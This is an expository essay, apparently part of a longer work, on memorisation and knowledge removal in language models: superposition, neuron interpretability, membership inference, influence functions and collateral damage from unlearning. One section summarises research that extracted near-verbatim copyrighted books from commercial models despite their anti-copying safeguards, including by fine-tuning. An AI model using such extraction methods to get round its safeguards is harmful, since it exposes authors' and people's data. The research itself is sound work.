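Those models had unlimited training data, so they had no particular examples to memorise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on fixed datasets of different sizes. They had reason to expect superposition, because a language model that reserved one neuron for each memorised passage would leave most of its neurons unused most of the time. The model never has to produce two passages at the same point in a text, so the directions that represent them can overlap with little risk of interference.

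Each input had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were nonzero on average. The researchers scaled every input to length 1 and trained the models to reconstruct it from two hidden numbers. Training took 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set.

In models trained on few examples, the feature directions looked scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. With $T$ examples, each took up $2/T$ of a dimension. The models had stored each example as if it were a single feature and had learned nothing about features in general. Henighan and colleagues suggest, as a naive first theory, that memorisation consists of storing examples in this way.

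In models trained on about 5,000 examples or more, the arrangement reversed. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, the model largely ignored the other 9,995, and each training example's position depended on its features. With roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither plot showed a clear pattern.

The models also did worst on new inputs in this middle range. As the training set grew, the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent, whereas more data normally helps a model. At the peak the loss was about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of 1 that a model would get by outputting only zeros, since every input has length 1. Henighan and colleagues saw the same effect when they also varied the number of hidden dimensions. In some regions, a larger model or a larger training set made the results worse. The strength of the effect depended on the length of training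 and on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, though the middle one ran from about 100 examples to about 20,000 and the peak loss reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, used a tenth as many features and also found double descent. Jermyn also found that when a model started learning features depended on how often each feature occurred in the training set, and that weight decay had no effect on the timing. In models with two hidden dimensions, general features appeared once the training set contained each feature about ten times. The rule was less exact with more hidden dimensions.

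In this set-up, the number of training examples also affects how cleanly one can be removed. With thirty examples, a feature in one has about a 3% chance of occurring in any of the others. A developer could delete that example almost perfectly by setting the ten or so columns for its features to zero, since hardly anything else uses them. With 5,000 examples, each feature occurs in about five, so the same deletion would damage the model's reconstruction of other inputs. The data-level view predicts both results, the first when memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, and the second as cross-influence grows.

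### Both kinds in one model

A real training set contains some passages once and others hundreds of times. Jermyn imitated this by repeating one example in a set of 30,000, which is large enough for the model to learn features. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the model represented the repeated example with its own direction and learned four general features instead of the usual five.

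One table of weights now contains a memorised example and four general features, and their hidden vectors all share the same two dimensions, so both views apply to this model. Morris and colleagues' measurements suggest that something similar happens in language models.

Suppose a developer wants to remove the repeated example. Finding its direction and projecting it out would collapse the four general features onto a line, just as removing pathogens did. The developer can't set the example's column to zero either, because it doesn't have one. Its hidden vector is a sum of about ten feature columns, and each of those features occurs in about thirty other examples. Unlike either method, retraining without the five copies would restore the missing fifth feature. The retrained model is the reference for judging removal, and it stores more general features than the original does. A developer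 who compares a treated model only with the original would miss that memorising the example kept the original from learning the fifth feature.

The geometry also suggests why Ada's phone number could be hard to find, even though it is easy to delete. If the model stores the number as a direction that is active only after a particular stretch of text, a researcher who studies the model's activations on ordinary text will almost never see that direction.

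### Neurons with one main job

Language models have far more neurons than a toy model has hidden dimensions, and in late 2026 researchers disagreed about how far superposition describes the neurons between a language model's attention layers. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that carries each layer's results to the next.

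Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued against superposition in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, after helping to establish the opposite view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found what looked like a car detector spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons in an image model, and this became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now retracts that interpretation because no later part of the network reads the combination back out. He also reports that ordinary changes to the same model's architecture, with its size and training data held fixed, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

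For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed in small steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains those letters. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

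*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November as a more technical companion to the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The researchers studied a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second use for tornadoes.

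*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Researchers have said that a neuron has a single meaning when it fires on similar inputs, when a short description fits it, when it plays one causal role, or when nobody can split it further. The same neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. The choice of network also matters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that combinations of neurons described AlexNet, an older image model, better than individual neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim that older architectures were the messy ones.

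Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), questions how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they ask which texts Goodfire used and list types of text that would be a harder test, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. This matters for removal because someone trying to recover deleted knowledge is likely to use unusual inputs.

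None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. That view seems sensible given the evidence. The toy model's hidden numbers don't pass through a ReLU, so they are more like the residual stream than like neurons. If the view is right, the pentagon is still a reason for caution about projecting a direction out of the residual stream, while changes to neurons may have fewer side effects.

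### A fact spread over readable neurons

Even a clean neuron does not correspond to a single fact, since a neuron for mayors would be used for every mayor, not only Ada. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to what a developer needs to know because they examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output.

The researchers used the J-lens to see what a neuron contributed. The J-lens is a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They then switched neurons off to see what each fact depended on. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related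 to the fact, and the model recalled facts along several paths through such concepts.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is clean by Shone and Dunlap's measure because it contributes a single concept. But a developer who switched it off to remove knowledge of password cracking would weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. The model would probably still name the tool, because other neurons also contribute to that answer.

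The most direct reply to Goodfire concerns numbers. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts) the share fell with size, but the number rose:

| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
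|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. inneratom-ai also looked at why expert neurons seem so selective. In two models with experts, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

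These figures address the claim about sparsity, but not whether each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They also cover everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar, style and context, so they do not show that a single fact occupies twenty times as many neurons in the largest Gemma as in the smallest. Still, someone tracing a fact through a large model has many more active neurons to search.

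### Distributed, unreadable, inseparable

People who argue that removing knowledge is infeasible often switch between three claims. Knowledge is distributed if many parts of the network contribute to it. It is unreadable if nobody can tell what those parts contribute. It is inseparable if no change to the weights can remove it without damaging other knowledge that the reference model would have kept.

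There is good evidence that facts are distributed, from the network of sixteen propositions to the many neurons that Shone and Dunlap had to change. The claim that these facts are unreadable has become less plausible in 2026, at least for neurons in open models on ordinary text. Even where researchers can't read them, the reason may only be that they have chosen the wrong description. For example, the small-data models of Henighan and colleagues seemed to contain a disordered set of features until they were described as an orderly arrangement of examples.

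Neither claim implies that knowledge is inseparable. The features in the pentagon share all their dimensions, but a developer who knows which column belongs to a feature can delete it without harming the others. A readable part can still combine two uses, as the neuron for "John" does. To separate them, a developer would change what activates the neuron and keep the vector it contributes.

This can be put in numbers. Suppose the neuron responds equally to a direction $a$ for password cracking and a direction $b$ for the Gospels, both of length 1, and that the overlap between them is $k$. If the developer simply subtracts the response to $a$, the response to $b$ falls by the fraction $k$. With the overlap of neighbours in the pentagon, 0.31, the model would lose almost a third of the neuron's contribution to the Gospel answer. A better change subtracts only along the part of $a$ that is at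 right angles to $b$. That leaves the response to $b$ intact, and makes the change larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - k^2}}$$

At $k = 0.31$ the factor is 1.05, so the change has to be only 5% larger to protect the Gospel answer. At $k = 0.99$ the factor is about 7, and a change that large is more likely to disturb things the developer did not think to protect. Separation is impossible at this neuron only when $k = 1$. How hard it is to separate two subjects is therefore a matter of degree, as Wybitul and colleagues' experiment suggested, and it depends on the particular model and pair of subjects, such as biology and medicine, rather than on neural networks in general. A developer cannot get $k$ from a diagram of how a model stores knowledge, and has to measure the overlap or make the change and measure the damage.

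## Finding out whether a model has memorised a particular record

Before measuring what a removal would damage, a developer has to find out whether the model has memorised the record. The easiest first step is to search the training data for Ada's phone number. Finding the forum post there does not show that the model memorised the number, because the model may have learned nothing from the post. Ada cannot search the data, so she can only test the model.

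### Prompting with the start of a text

The simplest test is to give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it produces the rest. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of training data, prompt the model with the first 50 and compare its output with the last 50. The model uses greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step. In Ada's case the prompt would be the forum post up to the number.

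If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage exactly, the passage must be encoded in its weights. But a model can complete predictable text without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues point out, for example, that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. As they enlarged a training set that contained no duplicates, the share of training passages their models could complete fell until it matched the share for passages the models had never seen. All the remaining successes were therefore due to generalisation. A tester needs a control made of similar text that cannot have been in the training data.

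Failure to reproduce a record is weaker evidence than success, because the model may still have memorised it. The memorised text may be the second most probable continuation, come out with one word changed, or need a longer prompt. Chatbots also tend to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, so the test works best on models without chat training.

### Measuring the probability of the exact continuation

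A tester who can see the model's probabilities does not need to generate anything. If the prompt is the first $a$ tokens of a text $z$ and the continuation is the next $j$, the probability of producing it exactly is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

One run of the model over the text gives the probability of each token in the continuation, and $p_z$ is the product of these probabilities. A $p_z$ of 0.5 means that the model will produce the exact continuation in about half of attempts. Such values are rare for long texts. Even if each of 50 tokens had a probability of 90%, the product would be only 0.5%.

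In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a 50-token continuation as extracted if the model's probability of generating it, $p_z$, is at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check the threshold, they tested models on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, $p_z$ was below a trillionth of the threshold for every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

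The greedy test misses some passages that this one finds. A follow-up paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B continues exactly about 14% of the time. The greedy test fails on it because a slightly different wording is a little more probable. Counting near-exact continuations too raises the probability to at least 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, including near-exact continuations raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

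Near-exact matches are no use for a phone number, since one wrong digit makes it someone else's. The 0.1% threshold is also unsuitable, because it was meant for 50 tokens of prose. In the invented example, even a model trained without the post assigns Ada's digits a probability of 0.001, which meets the threshold. If all the numbers in her town began with the same seven digits, the model could reach that probability by guessing the last three.

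A better test would compare Ada's number with the alternatives. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that if the target was chosen at random from a known set, a model that never saw it is no more likely to rank it first than any other member of the set. Such a model would rank Ada's number first among the 1,000 possible endings only one time in a thousand. This figure is approximate, because phone companies do not assign numbers quite at random. Even if her number ranked first, the test would not show whether the model learned it from the forum post or from another copy.

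This comparison does not work for the fact that she is mayor, because her name was not drawn at random. The model gives her name a probability of 0.95, which shows that it has learned the fact, but a model might predict her name from a page that calls her a leading candidate.

### Books held nearly word for word

In their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books, moving a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time. Most models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose extractable continuations covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically all of Orwell's *1984*. Its average extraction rate over random passages from Books3, the collection the books came from, was only about 0.6%, so an individual author can learn very little from a low average.

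The tester supplies the true text before each continuation, so high coverage does not establish that the model can produce a whole book. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which the researchers describe as an extreme case.

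Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025, which had safeguards against such copying. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

| Model | What counts as recovered | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Exact 50-token continuations with a probability of at least 1% | 90.9% |
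| Llama 1 65B | The same | 25.5% |
| Pythia 12B | The same | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Near-exact long passages | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | The same | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same | 4.0% |

The commercial models ran with different settings, so their figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but its 4.0% is still about 3,200 words. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. As expected, the experiments extracted no text of a novel published after the models were trained.

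A low figure can also change with the method, so a failed prompt is poor evidence that a text is absent. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on one set of books made three commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books outside that set.

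### How much fits into a model

A model can hold whole novels even though its capacity is tiny compared with its training data, because it does not spread that capacity evenly. Morris and colleagues measure the memorisation of a text $x$ in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of such texts. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to write down a text of probability $p(x)$, so the model saves

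$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

bits if it finds the text more probable than the reference does. The saving for Ada's number is $\log_2(0.90/0.001)$, or 9.8 bits. For her office it is about 5 bits against a model trained without any of the forty news pages, but only 0.015 bits against a model that missed one of them.

They got their capacity figure of about 3.6 bits per weight by enlarging a dataset of random strings until the total of these savings stopped rising, then dividing that total by the number of weights. Using twice as many bits to store each weight raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

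The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on what it has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for random labels.

A model with 70 billion weights can hold about 252 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight. If a good model needs one bit per character to store what it cannot predict from general knowledge of English, *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, takes up about a millionth of that capacity. But a training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four characters per token, would need 60 trillion bits. The model has room for about 0.4% of it, or less if it also learns anything general. At 0.8 bits per weight, the share falls to about 0.1%. Most records therefore cannot be stored whole, but the calculation cannot show whether a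 particular record is.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data. The simplest version classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below some cut-off. This can detect records that cannot be extracted. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 even though the models could not complete a single passage. But it gets harder as the training set grows, and Morris and colleagues predict from their formula that, for most current language models, it does no better than guessing on an average record.

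A model may have a low loss on a record only because the text is easy to predict. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) developed a stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the tested model's loss on the record is more typical of. They also argued that such tests should be judged by how many training records they identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other records, since a test with a good average score can still wrongly flag many records.

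Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this attack with thousands of reference models of up to a billion weights. Their score was the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record the model wasn't trained on, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for models trained on a recommended amount of data in a single pass. Ten passes over the data raised one model's score to 0.80.

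In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 records that a test ranked as most likely to be in the training data had been in it. Training had left a measurable trace of these records, but none could be extracted in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The other 287 had never been in the training data, which is far too many errors for a test meant to support a complaint.

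Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests also often classify close neighbours of a training record as members. A forty-first news page about Ada, written after the model was trained, might well look like training data because the model has already learned the same facts from the first forty. For the phone number, ranking the possible endings is more convincing because its error rate is known.

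### Comparing with a model that never saw the record

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the record and compare the two models, as in Feldman's memorisation score. Only this test measures the effect of training on the record, which is large for Ada's forum post and very small for a single news page. Retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers try to estimate the result from the trained model.

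Influence functions do this by asking what would happen if one example counted slightly more. Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and give example $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$w(\epsilon) = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, w) + \epsilon L(z_m, w)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the shift in the weights, and the chain rule then gives the change in any output $f$, such as the log-probability of Ada's number:

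$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, w^*), \qquad \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, w^*)$$

Removing the example means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, as *Under the Influence* (2026) explains. The predicted change in $f$ is then $\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, w^*)$.

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and multiplying a push on the weights by its inverse gives the distance they move. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push of 1 moves the weights by 0.1 in the first and by 10 in the second. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) makes the general point that an example moves the solution furthest along flat directions. In these directions, the rest of the data does little to hold the weights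 in place.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. It also has no inverse if some directions are completely flat. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual remedy for flat directions, damping, which adds a constant to every curvature. With a constant of 0.1, the push of 1 moves the weights by 10 in a flat direction instead of infinitely far. Damping also shrinks the movement in the direction with curvature 0.1, from 10 to 5.

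In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by using an approximation of the Hessian that needs less compute. In larger models, the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the query. A text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. Pages that say "Ada Lindqvist is the mayor" might therefore have little effect on how the model completes "The mayor is", so a tester should try both orders.

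### Better attribution, from facts and features to pages

It was doubtful that these estimates predicted the results of retraining. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, training that had not clearly converged, and the fact that a change in weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that the formula describes adjusting a model from its finished weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats an influence score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight in training, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without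 it.

*MAGIC* (2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the entire training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation gives the effect of every training example on one query, and it predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly. This is a large improvement for a developer who can reproduce the training run, but Ada could not use it. The method predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members, which may be inaccurate for redundant pages such as the forty about Ada.

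*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that earlier work on tracing facts found that the most influential passages are often not the ones that state the fact, though the gap narrows as models grow. A page about how towns elect mayors could affect the answer about Ada without mentioning her. Deleting that page would be the wrong response to her request, so the developer should combine influence scores with an ordinary text search.

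The output $f$ in the formula can be anything differentiable, including the activity of one part of the network, so attribution can also connect features with training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features to the training samples that shaped them, and checks the results by removing or adding such samples during training. *Concept Influence* (2026) also combines attribution with interpretability. The developer who wants to remove biology might be able to find relevant unlabelled pages by searching for those that most strengthened the features for cells or enzymes, which could include the gardening advice.

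### Whether memorised text sits apart in the weights

A developer who knows that a model has memorised a record would also like to know where it is stored. Merullo and colleagues agree with earlier studies, including Hase and colleagues (2023), that memorised text is hard to trace to one place and is probably spread widely. But their method separates memorised text in bulk, using the same curvature that appears in influence functions.

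The loss for a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change in the weights spoils the recitation. But the sharp direction differs from passage to passage, so each one looks flat when averaged over all the passages. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1, which is ten times sharper.

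The researchers therefore split the weights of three layers of OLMo-2 7B into components and deleted those with the lowest average curvature. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. In a separate test, recitation of historical quotations fell to 16.1%. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8.

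The effect on other abilities varied widely. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source text provided, but only 74–86% on factual recall and 66–74% on mathematics. In one problem it wrote the same correct reasoning as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Memorised text is therefore partly separate from general ability, but it shares the flat directions with arithmetic and factual recall.

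Curvature is also a poor test of whether a model has memorised a particular record. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure can show when an image generator as a whole has begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image it was trained on.

The edit by Merullo and colleagues reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The name of a small town's mayor is also a rare fact, so an edit meant to stop the model from outputting Ada's phone number could easily also remove its knowledge of the office she holds, and of the offices held by many people who had not requested any removal.

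## Estimating what else will be damaged

A developer would rather find such losses before changing the model. Removing a fact such as Ada's office can damage other knowledge for two reasons. The model may use the same internal parts for other facts, so changing those parts affects those facts too. Other facts may also imply the removed one, in which case the model can work it out again unless the developer removes some of them as well.

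Even if a model stored every fact in separate weights, it could still infer one fact from others. If it knew that Ada chairs the town council and that the mayor always chairs it, it could infer that Ada is mayor. Unrelated facts can also share a neuron. The neuron for "John" is used for both a password cracker and a Gospel, though neither implies anything about the other.

### Six models that separate biology to different degrees

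The most direct evidence on shared representations comes from an experiment by Wybitul and colleagues. Earlier studies had used the same model throughout and varied the data or the removal method, so their results could have had other causes. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model instead, keeping the data and removal method fixed. They trained six models with 254 million weights each, every one on about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Depending on the model, they used selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. This method steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small group of weights.

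They then checked whether this had separated biology from the other subjects. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over each test text and scaled the result to length 1, so each text became a point and each subject a cloud of points. They compared the clouds using three measures. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within two clouds with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space with many more dimensions and takes the squared distance between the clouds' averages there. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far one cloud's points would have to move along each line to match the other's.

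Biology became more separate by all three measures as the share of special training grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The values are comparable only for the same pair of subjects. They can show that one model separates biology from medicine better than another model, but not that medicine is closer to biology than chemistry is.

The researchers compared the damage at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes the correct next token about a third less probable on average. Gradient ascent, which directly raises the loss on biology, and RMU, which misdirects the model's activations on biology texts, each did about a quarter as much damage in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. With the third method, which drives the weights away from their original values, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3. RMU did so little damage to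 unrelated subjects in all the models, about a hundredth of what the third method did, that a fourfold reduction may not matter much in practice.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science are harder to protect because the removal methods received examples from biology and unrelated subjects, but none from these related fields. Under gradient ascent, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much as the most separated models. RMU showed no clear pattern.

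Wybitul and colleagues caution that their change to the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. For example, the procedure concentrates knowledge of biology in a few weights, and this alone might reduce the harm a removal method does, even if the activations overlapped as much as before. The experiment is still good evidence that damage depends on how a model has organised its knowledge, whichever property is responsible.

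### Erasing horses from an image generator

If overlap causes damage, a developer might be able to predict the damage by measuring the overlap first. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* tests this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The researchers recorded the model's activations for prompts that produce a target concept and calculated the median distance between two of these activations. They estimated the entanglement $\kappa$ as the share of the activations that lie within that distance of an activation for some neighbouring concept. The estimate was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

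Erasing "horse" with ESD, a mild method, stopped the model from drawing horses on request, but the model still drew one for a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack. It could also still draw donkeys. STEREO, a more aggressive method, removed the jockey's horse as well, but it ruined the model's ability to draw donkeys. Across thirteen methods and five targets, no method on average both suppressed the target in more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of the model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. STEREO suppressed the target in 99.8% of images and kept 18% of that accuracy.

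STEREO did more damage where the estimates were higher. The model kept 32% of its accuracy on the neighbours of "castle", 28% for "cat", 15% for "horse", 14% for "bear" and 2% for "dog". Much of this loss is what a correct removal should produce, because the neighbours of "horse" include mares and foals, and those of "dog" include puppies and labradors. A model trained without any pictures of horses could not draw a mare either, and mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 estimated for horses. Donkeys are a fairer test of unintended damage, as are the palaces and fortresses next to "castle", where STEREO destroyed two thirds of the accuracy despite the low estimate.

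The estimate is also a weak predictor by itself. As $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83 across five further targets, the accuracy kept on neighbours, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65% to 59%. The choice of method mattered far more. The value of $\kappa$ also depends on the image-generation step at which one measures it. For castles, it was 0.27 at step 25 of 50 and 0.77 at step 10. The ranking of concepts was more stable, so a developer can use it to decide which removals need the most care, but not to forecast how much the model will lose.

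### How damage falls with distance

For language models, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured damage as a function of how closely another topic is related to the target. They started from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biology, found up to a thousand related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article. If $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the treated one and $U$ the share of questions a model answers correctly, the damage at distance $x$ from the target $c$ is

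$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' : d(c,c') = x}\left[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\right]$$

The distance $d$ can be any measure of how related two topics are. The main results used the similarity of the articles' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. Such distances are reliable only for sorting topics into broad bands of relatedness. A ranked list of neighbours for the herbicide Agent Orange, for example, included a music album of that name, blood oranges and the colour orange.

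All eight removal methods applied to Llama 3 8B did the most damage close to hazardous biology, and for most of them the damage shrank with distance. Two of them, TAR and GradDiff, left large losses at every distance. A single score on a general knowledge test hides these differences, and earlier reports on the same treated models had described the loss as minimal.

The curves were nearly identical across four families of models, from which Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curves depend on the method rather than the model, though they ran only one method on all four families. Wybitul and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model matters a great deal. The results probably differ because the four families had all gone through ordinary training on similar text and so were about equally entangled, whereas Wybitul and colleagues made their models differ on purpose. A developer with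 an ordinary model can probably learn something from published curves for the same method, but one who has trained a model to keep biology separate cannot.

### Losing entities that nobody asked to remove

Distance in meaning doesn't catch everything. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing some people, places or things from a model can damage its knowledge of others that appear unrelated. To measure overlap, they put each name into the same set of prompts and recorded the activations at the name. With $h_i$ for the average activations of entity $i$ at one layer, the overlap of two entities is

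$$\rho(i,j) = \cos\left(C^{-1/2} h_i,\; C^{-1/2} h_j\right)$$

$C$ is the covariance of the activations over all the entities, and multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$, known as whitening, makes the activations vary equally in every direction. Whitening is necessary because a few directions dominate a language model's activations and make everything look similar. Suppose activations vary ten times as much in one direction as in another. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) then have a cosine of 0.98, although they have opposite signs in the second direction. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Li and colleagues count two entities as superposed if their cosine after whitening reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.

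The experiments tested a Llama and a Qwen model on general facts, medical terms and demographic groups, using two removal methods. A separate model scored the answers 0, 0.5 or 1. Scores for entities that overlapped with the removed ones, but that nobody had asked to remove, fell by 0.331 on average, while scores for unrelated control entities fell by 0.082. After a request of the same size with randomly chosen entities, the losses were 0.052 and 0.027, respectively. When asked what Nintendo is, one damaged model repeated the word "known" over and over.

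The names of overlapping entities had almost no spelling in common (0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1). They were moderately similar in meaning (0.657), so a reviewer might notice some of the links but would miss many.

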